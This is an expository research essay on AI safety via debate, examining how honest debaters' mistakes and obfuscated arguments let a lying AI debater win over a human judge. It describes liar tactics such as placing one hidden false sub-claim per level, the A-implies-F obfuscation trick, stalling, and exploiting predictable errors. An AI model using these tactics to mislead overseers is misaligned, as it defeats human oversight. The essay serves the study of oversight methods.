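# How much honest error recursive AI debate can tolerate

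## Recursive debate and the kinds of honest mistake

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a human judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy, so that after training a user could accept a system's opening answer without running the debate.

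In recursive debate, one debater, the defender, states an answer and splits it into smaller claims that together support it. The other, the challenger, disputes one of these sub-claims. The defender then splits that sub-claim, and this repeats until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to settle. Whoever is right about that last claim wins the whole debate. The papers usually call the defender Alice or the prover, and the challenger Bob or the estimator. The honest debater, who argues for what it believes is true, can play either role, and so can the liar, who argues for an answer it knows is false.

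Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example from software in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The defender has written a pull request (a proposed change to a program) and claims that it works. The challenger acts as code reviewer and objects that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The defender traces the function on that input, step by step. The challenger disputes only one step, a call to a library function, and claims that the library does not behave as the defender stated. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the challenger replies that the production environment runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can now decide the debate by looking up the installed version, without reading the rest of the code.

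The complete case for the pull request is a tree. The root is the claim that the change works, the nodes below it are claims about functions and steps, and the leaves are checkable facts. The tree's depth $d$ is the number of levels of splitting, and its width $q$ is the number of sub-claims at each split. Checking everything would mean visiting $q^d$ leaves, or 1,024 for depth 10 and width 2. The debaters follow a single path, and the judge looks at one leaf. Irving and colleagues argue that this path, if strong opponents chose it, is evidence about the entire tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

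The parties need an aggregation rule, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines as a simple procedure, agreed on before the debate, that takes the answers to the sub-claims and returns the answer to the claim. If the rule accepts a split, it must return the right answer whenever all the sub-answers are right. The simplest rule is AND, under which the claim holds if every sub-claim holds. A record of a long computation splits naturally in this way, since the whole record is correct exactly when both halves are. Repeatedly halving the record of a $T$-step computation gives a tree of width 2 and depth $\log_2 T$. Another possible rule is majority vote, for instance where a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it support it.

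Two other rules of the 2018 game matter a good deal for honest mistakes. First, a debater cannot change course. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation, Alice proposes Alaska, Bob answers with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii. Irving and colleagues write that Bob should win because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. They concede that this is unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk, but argue that in trained play both sides already use the best arguments they have. Second, one refuted point is enough to lose, however many good points the debater made. A single path would show very little about the tree without these rules, but they also leave an honest debater no way to take back a mistake.

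### Where the 2018 result needs a perfect debater

The theorem of Irving and colleagues concerns PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can decide using an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation takes. For every problem in PSPACE there is a judge that runs in polynomial time, and so does far less work than the problem seems to demand, such that optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps gives the right answer. The proof is short. A textbook result of complexity theory lets one write any such problem as a formula

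$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

where $q$ is the question and $H$ is the judge's final check. (This $q$ is unrelated to the width.) Read as a game, the answer is "yes" exactly when the first player has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever the second player replies, the first has a further statement, and so on, until $H$ accepts.

If the formula is true, a good opening exists, but the debater may not find it. Suppose the true answer is "yes" and an honest first player states some $x_0'$ that is not a good opening. The rest of the formula, with $x_0'$ filled in, is then false, so the opponent has a winning strategy from there even though it is arguing for the wrong answer. Optimal play excludes this case by definition.

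In a recursive debate about counting primes, Alice states how many primes there are in a range and how many are in its lower half, which together fix the number in the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob picks a half with a false count. They repeat this until a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, gives a small example. The liar claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. It then has to claim that there are 5 primes up to 10, and next that there are 2 primes above 5 and up to 10. The liar loses because 7 is the only prime in that range.

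Two variations, invented for illustration, each change a single move. In the first, the liar supports its answer of 9 by claiming 5 primes up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20. The 4 is correct. If an honest challenger miscounts and disputes the upper half, the debate never returns to the false half, and the challenger loses despite being right that the answer isn't 9. In the second variation, the honest debater defends the correct answer, 8, but splits it into 5 and 3. The sum is still right, but both halves are wrong, so the liar can dispute either one and win.

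Besides its theorem, the 2018 paper rests the practical value of debate on an informal claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Even where it holds, it only compares the difficulty of the two tasks. Refuting a lie could be easier than lying and still fail one time in twenty, and under the rules that failure would lose the debate. Irving and colleagues recognize this gap. They write that no practical system will reach optimal play, so what matters is play near the optimum, where they hope both agents will remain honest while sometimes missing arguments. They call this hope "far from a solid argument". OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), also warns that nothing guarantees optimal play or correct statements.

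Later papers divide the guarantee into completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a defender of a true answer can win, whatever the challenger does. Soundness means that a challenger can beat a defender of a false answer, whatever that defender does. Li and colleagues write that completeness holds for a defender who decomposes every claim "honestly and correctly". Good intent ensures honesty but not correctness. Under their completeness theorem, correctness requires the defender to be able to produce the sub-claims below every node of the tree and to answer each of them. For soundness, they point out that the 2018 result requires the challenger itself to determine which sub-claim is flawed. A defender's mistakes therefore threaten completeness and a challenger's mistakes threaten soundness, and a protocol may well tolerate more of one kind than the other.

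Debaters must also find a suitable tree. In the discussion under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on the foundations of debate, a commenter named Rohin separates the assumption that such a tree exists from the assumption that the debaters are strong enough to find it. In a suitable tree, a human can verify the leaves, and can verify each step given the right sub-answers. Debate requires less of the human than methods in which the human does the splitting, but more of the AI systems. An honest debater with the right answer but a bad split gets no credit for the answer. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, a debater loses immediately if the aggregation rule rejects its split, and the rule may reject even a valid split if it is hard to verify.

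### What counts as a slip

A debater slips when it tries to play honestly but makes a move that departs from what correct honest play requires at that point. The examples so far include several kinds of slip.

1. A wrong answer to a sub-claim. The defender states $z_i$ for sub-claim $y_i$ and the correct answer is the opposite. The 5 and 3 above are slips of this kind.
2. A faulty decomposition. Each sub-claim may be true and correctly answered, and still they do not establish the claim, or the agreed rule does not accept them as a split of it.
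3. A challenge to a true sub-claim. In a game with one path this is also a failure to challenge the false one. The rules of Barnes and colleagues let a debater raise several objections in a round, of which only one goes forward, and as a precaution the team let the malicious debater choose among those still in dispute. One bad objection next to three good ones could then be the one that decides the debate.
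4. A true claim badly argued. Debaters in those experiments had 250 characters for an argument, and phrases such as "the displacement due to the iceberg" turned out to have many reasonable readings. The judge could not simply rule against whoever was ambiguous, because the honest debater would inevitably be ambiguous too.
5. An imprecise probability. Where an argument combines many pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its confidence is too high. In prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, assigning probabilities to sub-claims is the challenger's whole task.

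The last kind of mistake differs from the others because it can be larger or smaller. If the right probability is 0.60, stating 0.62 is a smaller error than stating 0.90, and a scoring rule can penalize it less, whereas a yes-or-no answer is either right or wrong.

Most slips need not change who wins the debate. The judge never sees a wrong answer on a branch that the challenger does not pursue, and a liar cannot exploit a wrong answer it overlooks. A slip that does change who wins is called a decisive slip.

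A lie differs from a slip only in what the debater knows, which the judge cannot see. Barnes and colleagues instructed judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest, and to rule against a debater on compelling evidence that it had lied or misled. A slip that looks like such evidence loses the debate just as a lie would. A slip can also become a lie if the debater notices it and defends it anyway, and in the two-player game the ban on changing course gives the debater a reason to do so. Irving and colleagues observe that a debater has a motive to go on defending its own earlier "lie or unintentional misstatement". They consider a variant with a fresh agent at every step, which would remove the motive but force the judge to score single statements in the middle of a debate.

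Human judges make errors too, unlike the judge in the 2018 theorem, which has limited computing power but never errs. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) holds that random errors in human input should average out over training, leaving systematic errors, such as shared biases, as the concern. Irving has since written about strengthening debate protocols against systematic errors. The argument about random errors does not extend to debaters, because a judge's random errors favour neither side on average, while a debater's slips have an opponent looking for them. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda makes a related point about the small share of failures that theoretical guarantees usually permit. Learning theory treats these failures as randomly scattered, but in the worst case, according to the institute, an advanced model controls where they occur.

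A slip is an error that the same debater would usually avoid on a second attempt, so failing at a problem beyond the debater's ability is not a slip. More attempts do not help against an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. *Debate update* reports this difficulty from experiments with human debaters. The distinction is blurry in practice, since errors on a hard sub-claim that a debater gets right six times in ten are partly slips and partly failures of ability.

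A slip rate also has to be defined per question or per answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for an imperfect defender. They assume that it answers every sub-claim in the decomposition correctly on at least a fraction $1-\gamma$ of questions, and they assume nothing about its answers on the rest. At most a fraction $\gamma$ of questions therefore contain any wrong answers. One question can involve a great many answers, so a debater with a very low slip rate per answer may still have a large $\gamma$.

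Barnes and colleagues count optimal play as honest if, against every dishonest strategy, the judge prefers the honest debater more than half the time. This is a natural criterion for how much honesty is enough, but they had a perfectly honest and helpful debater in mind. For a fallible debater in a tree of depth $d$ and width $q$ with a given aggregation rule, the question is at what slip rate, per answer or per level, it stops winning more often than the liar best able to exploit its errors.

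## What the honest side and the liar must each get right

The argument that a liar needs only one honest slip has four premises:

1. The last disputed claim decides the entire debate.
2. A slip puts the liar on the true side of the dispute.
3. The honest debater cannot take the slip back.
4. The liar then stays on the true side until the judge decides.

If all four hold, one mistake by the honest debater at any level is enough for the liar to win.

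In recursive debate, the last claim decides the outcome by definition. Other designs avoid this. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes one in which the judge scores every exchange and the scores add up, so a debater that gave one bad answer loses some points but has no reason to keep defending it.

Whether a debater can take back a mistake depends on the rules. The 2018 game forbids it, but Barnes and colleagues sometimes allowed it. When one debater raised an objection, the other could either challenge it or concede it, and a conceded objection became part of the conceding side's own argument. Only a challenged objection could move the debate down a level. A debater that recognized its mistake when the objection came could therefore repair it by conceding. Once it challenged the objection, it could no longer do so, because whoever won the round about that objection won the game.

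A ban on changing course also restricts the liar, and Irving and colleagues measured how much this helps the honest player. They had two programs argue over which handwritten digit an image showed by taking turns revealing pixels to a weak classifier that acted as judge. With six pixels, the honest player won 74.4% of games when the liar could leave its false answer open, and 88.9% when the liar had to name a digit in advance. With four pixels, the figures were 59.7% and 85.2%. Neither player could misstate a pixel, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the ban hurts an honest debater that makes a mistake.

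The other two premises need more care. A slip has different effects in the two honest roles, and the liar can make mistakes too.

### The honest defender

To defend a true claim under the AND rule, the defender must state only true sub-claims, because the challenger may dispute any of them. In a debate of depth 10 and width 2, the defender states 20 of the 2,046 sub-claims in the full tree. It doesn't know in advance which 20, so it has to be able to argue well anywhere in the tree. It also can't hedge by marking a doubtful sub-claim as false, because the AND rule would then reject the split.

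A false sub-claim puts the liar on the true side only if the liar disputes it. If one of $q$ sub-claims is false, a liar choosing at random would dispute it with probability $1/q$. A capable liar should do much better. A debater usually avoids a slip on a second attempt, and if the debaters are two copies of one model, as Irving and colleagues suggest, the liar is in effect making a second attempt when it reads the sub-claims. The liar's job is also easier because it only has to check sub-claims that the defender had to invent.

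An honest debater with the right answer can still lose because of one badly chosen sub-claim. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano give an example from their debates about physics problems, showing part of an argument tree for the correct answer to a question about icebergs. The tree already had more than 20 nodes, with only one branch worked out to a leaf. According to a note beside it, the honest side would probably lose if the judge examined one particular node, because the node's author had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would support it. The honest debater would have had to go back and rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

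Rules meant to catch liars can also make an honest defender's job harder. Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what came later, so a liar can't fit its answer to it. The questioner may ask about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes best. If an honest copy makes a mistake in 5% of its answers, independently each time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten answers contains a mistake the liar can quote.

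### The honest challenger

Against a lying defender, the honest challenger makes one choice per level, so ten choices in a debate of depth 10. It must pick a false sub-claim at every level, but it does not have to judge all the sub-claims to find one. If it picks a true sub-claim, the liar then has a true claim to defend.

The liar does not have to notice this slip, because a challenger that disputes a true sub-claim has itself moved the debate to a point on which the liar is right. A defender's false sub-claim is harmless until someone disputes it. The premise that a slip puts the liar on the true side therefore always holds for the challenger, but it holds for the defender only if the liar finds the slip.

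When later steps in an argument build on earlier ones, a debater can lose by disputing the wrong false statement. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake. This commits her to accepting everything before the lemma, so she can't keep rejecting earlier statements when Bob defends it. Now suppose, going beyond their example, that the lemma is false but follows correctly from an earlier theorem that is also false. Alice is right that the proof is flawed and that the lemma is false, but she still loses because Bob can show that the lemma follows from statements she has accepted.

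An honest debater may have to both make an argument and object to the liar's. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, each side does both in every round, with an argument of two to four claims. The team wanted this symmetry because honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack the liar's case and not build their own. But the symmetry also means that an honest debater can make a mistake in either role in every round.

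### The liar

When a liar defends a false claim with a split that the aggregation rule accepts, at least one of its sub-claims must be false. The same holds for whichever false sub-claim the challenger disputes next, and so on down to a false leaf. A lying defender's argument therefore always contains a false sub-claim, whereas an honest defender's might contain none.

The liar has this burden only if the split into sub-claims is valid. In the early debates of Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest side often broke the problem down wrongly and then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Barnes and Christiano responded by adding a question to every round about which answer that round's sub-claims favour, so that the honest debater can dispute the inference itself. This restores the liar's burden, but it also gives the honest challenger one more place to look for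 the flaw.

The liar's great advantage is that it chooses where to put the falsehood. In the earlier example, the liar claims there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8, with 4 in each half. It can claim 5 up to 10 and 4 above, or 4 and 5, so that only one half is false. Claiming 6 and 3 would be a mistake, because both halves would be false and any challenge would succeed. A competent liar will make only one false sub-claim per level and put it where the challenger is most likely to miss it.

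A liar in the challenger's role disputes a true claim. If the honest defender has made no mistake, every sub-claim is true and the liar loses whichever one it picks. It can only look for a mistake, or steer towards sub-claims where one seems likely.

### When the advantage passes back

The main objection to the argument is to its last premise. Once an honest debater's mistake leaves the liar with a true position, the liar has to defend that position correctly, and it can fail just as an honest debater can.

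Suppose the liar has claimed 5 primes up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20, and the honest challenger wrongly disputes the 4. The liar must now split a true claim, since the primes from 11 to 20 are 11, 13, 17 and 19. If the liar miscounts and claims 3 primes from 11 to 15 and 1 from 16 to 20, both halves are false. Whichever half the challenger disputes, it will be disputing a false claim, and it wins if it makes no further mistake.

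The winner is whoever holds the true side at the leaf. An honest debater that starts on the true side wins if the sides have swapped an even number of times, including zero. If the honest debater slips once, it loses only if the liar makes no mistakes on the remaining levels or the honest debater doesn't use them. The premise that the liar stays on the true side is not true in general.

How reassuring this is depends on how often the liar errs after the honest side slips. If the slip comes at the last level, the liar has nothing left to get wrong. If it comes earlier, the liar only has to argue honestly for something true, which is the easier side of the dispute if Irving and colleagues are right that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This is awkward for debate, because the more reliably the truth wins from a given position, the more reliably a liar keeps an advantage gained from a slip.

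Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, expect that a losing debater may deliberately complicate the debate, because a less predictable outcome gives it a better chance of winning. They also expect stronger debaters to win even from positions that favour their opponent. Both happen when people play Go. Irving and colleagues also point out that unpredictability helps the losing side, and suggest that judges award graded scores instead of a win or a loss, so that a debater is penalised for complications that worsen its average result.

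A liar defending a false claim knows it is behind and can look for complications that help it. An honest debater that has made a mistake usually doesn't know it is defending a false claim. It splits the claim in good faith without hiding the false part, so the liar should find that part fairly easily. Even if both sides make careless errors at the same rate, the advantage is probably more likely to pass to the liar than back to the honest debater.

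### Questions that burden one side more

Some questions ask more of the honest side from the start, even if nobody slips. Kovařík and Carey study them in a simple model that they call feature debate. The world consists of a long list of features, each with a value. The debaters know all the values, while the judge knows only how likely each value is. Each debater gives an answer between 0 and 1. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time, for $N$ rounds, and the judge forms a belief $\hat f$ from what they have revealed. If the answers are $a_1$ and $a_2$, the first debater's payoff is

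$$u_1 = |\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$$

and the second debater's is the opposite. A debater does well if the judge ends up closer to its answer than to its opponent's. The model assumes that nobody lies about a feature, since the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it.

Now let every feature be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the question be whether the first $K$ features are all 1. If they are, the honest debater has to reveal all $K$ of them, while the liar, which answers 0, can use its turns to reveal irrelevant features. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair. They prove that $N$ rounds are enough for any question that depends on at most $N$ features, because either debater can then reveal everything relevant by itself. If $N+1$ features are relevant, the error after $N$ rounds can be as large as the scale allows.

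A calculation that is not in the paper shows how wasted turns affect the outcome. Suppose $K$ and $N$ are both 10 and the honest debater wastes one turn on an irrelevant feature. The judge then knows nine of the ten relevant features and gives "all 1" a probability of 1/2, so the debate is a tie. After two wasted turns, the probability is 1/4 and the honest debater loses. The liar can waste all ten turns without hurting its chances. A human judge might grow suspicious of a debater that never mentions a relevant feature, but the judge in the model ignores the possibility that debaters select their evidence.

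Recursive debate removes much of this imbalance. The defender can assert in a single claim that all $K$ features are 1. A liar that denies this can no longer win just by withholding information. It must say which half of the list contains a 0, then which half of that half, until it names a single feature and the judge looks it up. Kovařík and Carey's model leaves out high-level claims and commitments, though they write that these seem critical for the success of debate. The honest defender still has to be right about all $K$ features, but it only has to argue through roughly $\log_2 K$ halvings of the list.

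Stalling is harder to remove. Kovařík and Carey construct a question with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. Neither affects the judge's belief until the liar reveals the problem. The judge's estimate then drops to 0, and the honest debater must spend its next turn revealing the fix. In a stronger version, one objection takes $k$ turns to answer. The liar can repeat this with further problems until the judge runs out of patience. An honest debater may run out of turns even if it never errs, and overlooking a single objection leaves the judge with a false impression.

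Barnes and Christiano describe a similar tactic in recursive debates. If both sides sometimes choose where the debate goes next, the liar can ask the same question every time it gets to choose, so the debate never reaches a claim the judge can understand. Their remedy was to deduct a small part of a debater's score each time it chooses, so that the liar loses points with every repetition.

### When the liar sets the challenger's error rate

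The challenger's error rate depends on the liar as well as the challenger, because the liar writes the sub-claims the challenger has to choose among. With an obfuscated argument, the liar can raise the error rate almost to that of blind guessing.

Barnes and Christiano define such arguments by what the debaters know. Both know that the conclusion is false. A few flawed steps make the argument invalid, but it is so large that a simple search is unlikely to find one. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

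Their simplest illustration relies on the fact that one can show a number is not prime without finding its factors. For every odd prime $p$, dividing $2^{p-1}$ by $p$ leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing $2^{220}$ by 221 leaves 16, so 221 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 13 and 17. The Miller–Rabin test, which refines this idea, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor such numbers in general, and the widely used RSA encryption relies on this.

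Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn the example into the following recursive debate about a number $x$ that is the product of two large random primes.

1. The question is whether $x$ is prime. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, so both know that it isn't.
2. The liar claims that $x$ is prime. It divides the candidate factors into $q$ intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The split is valid, since a number without a factor in any of the intervals would indeed be prime.
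3. The challenger knows that the liar is wrong about at least one interval. To say which, it would have to know roughly where a factor lies, and that is as hard as factoring. It has to guess.
4. If the interval it picks contains no factor, the liar is now telling the truth, and the challenger has lost.
5. If the interval does contain a factor, the liar divides it into $q$ smaller intervals and the challenger has to guess again.
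6. At the end a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it divides $x$.

A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so for 221 the liar only needs to cover the numbers from 2 to 14. To reach the factor 13, the challenger must choose 8–14 over 2–7, then 12–14 over 8–11, then 13–14 over 12, and finally 13 over 14. If it guesses each time, it succeeds with probability 1/16.

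If a challenger guesses evenly among $q$ sub-claims at each of $d$ levels, its probability of finding the flaw can be as low as $1/q^d$, but no lower, because every false claim has at least one false sub-claim. The probability is somewhat higher if the liar is careless. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay on the complexity theory of debate, notes that a liar that covers the whole range up to $x$ may have two false intervals, one for each prime factor. That hardly matters for large numbers. For RSA-2048, the 2,048-bit number that Barnes and Christiano use as their example, repeated halving takes roughly a thousand levels.

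A wrong guess here makes the debate go wrong in the same way as a slip, though it isn't one. The objection that the advantage can pass back doesn't apply. A liar defending a true claim can usually make a mistake in splitting it, but here it can't, because if an interval contains no factor, neither does any part of it. The liar can keep dividing intervals to the end without knowing which of its own claims are true.

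Irving and colleagues proposed letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute." An obfuscated argument is an extreme case of a lie that is easier to discover than to refute. The challenger already knows that the liar is lying, but cannot find the flaw in the liar's activations because the liar does not know where it is.

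The judge's view does not help either. Suppose the honest debater presents a proof that the primality test is reliable. The liar can reply that the proof must contain a mistake, although it cannot say where, which is what the honest debater says about the intervals. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. To tell them apart, the judge would have to check so many steps that, as Barnes and Christiano remark, the debaters might as well write out their full proofs for a checker.

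They do not think this example would cause trouble in practice. An honest debater could probably convince a judge that testing for primes is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake is good evidence for the proof but not for the intervals. They worry more about arguments that look like ordinary reasoning, and point to mathematical proofs that people believed for years before someone found the error.

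### What the physics debates showed

The worry came from debates between people over short, tricky physics problems. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a liar could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published three such arguments, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. There seemed to be no easy way to find the flaw without checking every node, and at the early branch points it was unclear which half contained the flaw.

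Barnes and Christiano then looked for a feature that would distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones, and found none that they trusted. The dishonest arguments did not follow the reasoning anyone would actually use to reach the answer, but honest arguments often don't either, because an expert has to replace intuitions and shortcuts with steps that the judge can follow. Both kinds of argument were long, and one error could defeat them. Two honest trees had around 30 nodes each with less than half expanded. At their leaves, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely. To favour the honest side, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

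This is evidence that such arguments exist outside cryptography, but it doesn't show how often they succeed. A small team built its own examples from a handful of problems in one field, and *Debate update* doesn't report how often honest challengers missed the flaw. The tactic's importance was less clear in debates without a fixed structure, because liars there already had easier tactics, such as being ambiguous or changing the subject.

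However, the recipe looks general. The liar picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The liar asserts it, argues that the answer follows, and repeats the process one level down. After many repetitions, the liar is either defending something true or has collected many false claims that it can assume.

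A version in pure logic can be checked by hand. To defend a false claim $F$, the liar picks an unrelated statement $A$ that nobody knows to be true or false, and asserts both $A$ and "$A$ implies $F$". Together these imply $F$, and exactly one of them is false: $A$ itself if $A$ is false, and "$A$ implies $F$" if $A$ is true. If the challenger disputes $A$, the liar picks another unknown statement $B$ and asserts "$B$ implies $A$" and "if $B$ implies $A$, then $A$". If $A$ is true, both are true and the challenger has already lost. If $A$ is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on $B$. The same trick works if the challenger disputes "$A$ implies $F$" instead. At each level where the liar defends a false claim, it asserts only the one false sub-claim it must, and it doesn't need to know which one that is.

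Researchers disagree about how often the conditions for this arise. In the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one commenter pointed out that the liar has to spread the probability of error over many leaves, and thought this might often be recognizably hard. Someone replied that weak forms are common. Whenever the task is to find the best of something, a defender can offer the best it has found so far while knowing that more work might turn up something better. In most such cases a challenger with more computing time would win, so one could run the debate twice, giving the extra time to a different side each time, and see whether the result changes. Factoring resists this test because there is little middle ground between having no idea what the factor is and having it.

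The essay explores a way to put some of the burden back on the liar. The challenger multiplies two primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of the defender which intervals contain a factor of the product. Since the challenger knows the factors, it can expose a defender that only pretends to know the answers. But the fresh copy might reply that it doesn't know, and the debaters would then have to argue over whether the planted problem was really as hard as the original. For some problems, such as certain puzzles built on cryptographic hash functions, nobody can efficiently plant a solution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a different approach in prover-estimator debate, where the challenger gives probabilities for the sub-claims instead of having to pick the false one.

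Barnes and Christiano were more pessimistic about debates in which the challenger does have to pick. They had hoped that debaters could show that an enormous argument was trustworthy by exploring small parts of it. They came to think that one could trust an argument only if a *random* path through it would be likely to expose a flaw. This holds if the argument is small enough to search, or so robust that only many flaws could make its conclusion false.

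## How the chance of a decisive mistake grows with depth

An honest defender that answers 99% of sub-claims correctly may win nine debates in ten or practically none, depending on what the liar knows about its mistakes. A simple model shows why. It is a calculation for illustration, with invented slip rates, and it rests on these assumptions:

1. The defender's opening claim is true. The tree has width 2 and depth 10, every split is valid, and the aggregation rule is AND, so a slip means asserting a false sub-claim.
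2. Each answer has a 1% chance of being a slip, whatever happens elsewhere in the tree.
3. The liar plays the challenger and never errs. It disputes any slip it can find and then keeps the true side to the end.
4. The defender cannot take an answer back, and the judge settles the last claim correctly.

The defender gives two answers at each level, and the liar disputes one of them. If the liar chooses without noticing slips, only the ten disputed answers matter. The defender gets all ten right with probability $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. If the liar checks both answers and disputes any slip it sees, the defender needs all 20 answers to be right, which happens with probability $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%.

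If the liar can foresee how the defender would answer anywhere in the tree, it can dispute one true sub-claim after another to steer the debate to any sub-claim the defender would get wrong. Since the liar picks the branch at every level, it can reach any of the 2,046 sub-claims. The defender is safe only if it would answer all of them correctly, and the chance of that is $0.99^{2046}$, or about one in a billion.

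Partial foresight falls in between. If the liar can see $k$ levels of answers below the current claim, it sees $2^{k+1}-2$ answers at the start and $2^k$ new ones after each of the next $10-k$ moves.

| Levels of answers the liar can see | Answers that must all be right | Chance of no usable slip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (it chooses blindly) | 10 | 90% |
| 1 (the answers on show) | 20 | 82% |
| 2 | 38 | 68% |
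| 3 | 70 | 49% |
| 5 | 222 | 11% |
| 10 (the whole tree) | 2,046 | about one in a billion |

Seeing three levels ahead is enough to make the liar more likely to win than the defender. To win 90% of debates, the defender could make at most one mistake per 95 answers against a blind liar, and one per 190 against a liar that checks the visible answers. Against a liar that foresees everything, the limit would be about one per 19,000.

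### Why predictable errors cost more than random ones

The defender's slip rate is the same in every row of the table, and only the number of places where the liar can look for a slip changes.

A random slip doesn't exist until the defender answers, so a liar planning its route through the tree has no reason to prefer one branch to another. A predictable error is one the defender would make every time, so the liar can plan a route to it. If the defender makes predictable errors on 1% of sub-claims, a tree of 2,046 sub-claims contains about 20 of them on average, and the liar has to reach only one.

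Testing the defender on randomly chosen sub-claims wouldn't distinguish the two cases, since the defender would score 99% in both. Asking each question several times would distinguish them, because a majority vote over the repeated answers would remove most of the random slips but leave the predictable errors.

The liar can also gain from knowing just where errors are likely, without foreseeing particular ones. Suppose a tenth of the sub-claims are hard, and the defender slips on 10% of those and never on the rest. The average slip rate is still 1%. But if the tree contains a path made up entirely of hard sub-claims and the liar follows it, the defender gets all ten disputed answers right with probability only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

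Complete foresight requires the liar to predict the defender's answer and know that it is wrong. Doing both is hard when the debaters are equally able. Irving and colleagues want evenly matched debaters, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. If both are copies of one model, the liar could rehearse the defender's answers. But if the defender makes an error reliably, the liar will probably make it too and think the answer is right. If the error is random, the liar can recognize it on a second attempt but couldn't have predicted it. The one-in-a-billion case therefore needs a liar with some other way to find weak spots, such as more time to think or a long record of which routes have won before.

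According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two language models both answer a question wrongly, they often give the same wrong answer, and more often if they come from the same developer or are both accurate overall. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two related models from Meta agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Choosing at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed on a third. If both debaters share an error, the liar can't knowingly exploit it, but neither debater will point it out to the judge.

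Experience with Go suggests that training can find weak spots that nobody had noticed. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Their programs didn't play Go well, but they won more than 97% of games by leading KataGo into serious blunders that had hardly mattered against ordinary opponents. Human experts could learn the method and win with it too.

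KataGo's developers then added positions based on the attack to its training. The new versions defended well against the original attacker, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that newly trained attackers still beat them. One won 91% of games by getting KataGo to give away two stones over and over, although this worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. Go has no honest side and no judge of claims, so these results don't measure how often liars would win debates. They show that a player can be far better than its opponent on average and still lose almost every game to one that has learned its weaknesses. Debate training also pits each debater against an opponent that benefits from its errors. If the honest debater keeps learning too, it may fix its weaknesses as the liar finds them, but KataGo's fixes left others open.

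### When errors come in groups

The model also assumes that slips are independent, which matters a great deal when the liar has foresight. A defender that gets everything right in 99% of debates and everything wrong in the other 1% still has a slip rate of 1% per answer, but it wins 99% of debates even if the liar can foresee every answer. For a less extreme case, suppose the 2,046 sub-claims are divided into 100 topics, and the defender has an independent 1% chance of misunderstanding each topic and getting all of its sub-claims wrong. The chance that the tree contains no slip is then $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. This chance depends on the number of separate chances to be wrong, which may be much smaller than the number of answers.

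In the 1980s, researchers found a similar problem in game-playing programs, which made worse decisions in some artificial games when they searched more moves ahead. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes later work that found the effect strongest when each position has many possible continuations and neighbouring positions have little to do with each other. The effect occurs in parts of real games such as chess but is not widespread in them. Arguments about the real world probably resemble chess in this respect, since neighbouring sub-claims usually draw on the same facts. If so, the figure of one in a billion is too pessimistic even for a liar with perfect foresight.

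Most evidence on language models comes from agents, which carry out long tasks step by step without an opponent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of this work, calls independent errors a useful null model but not an established law. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in which people had labeled the mistakes. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

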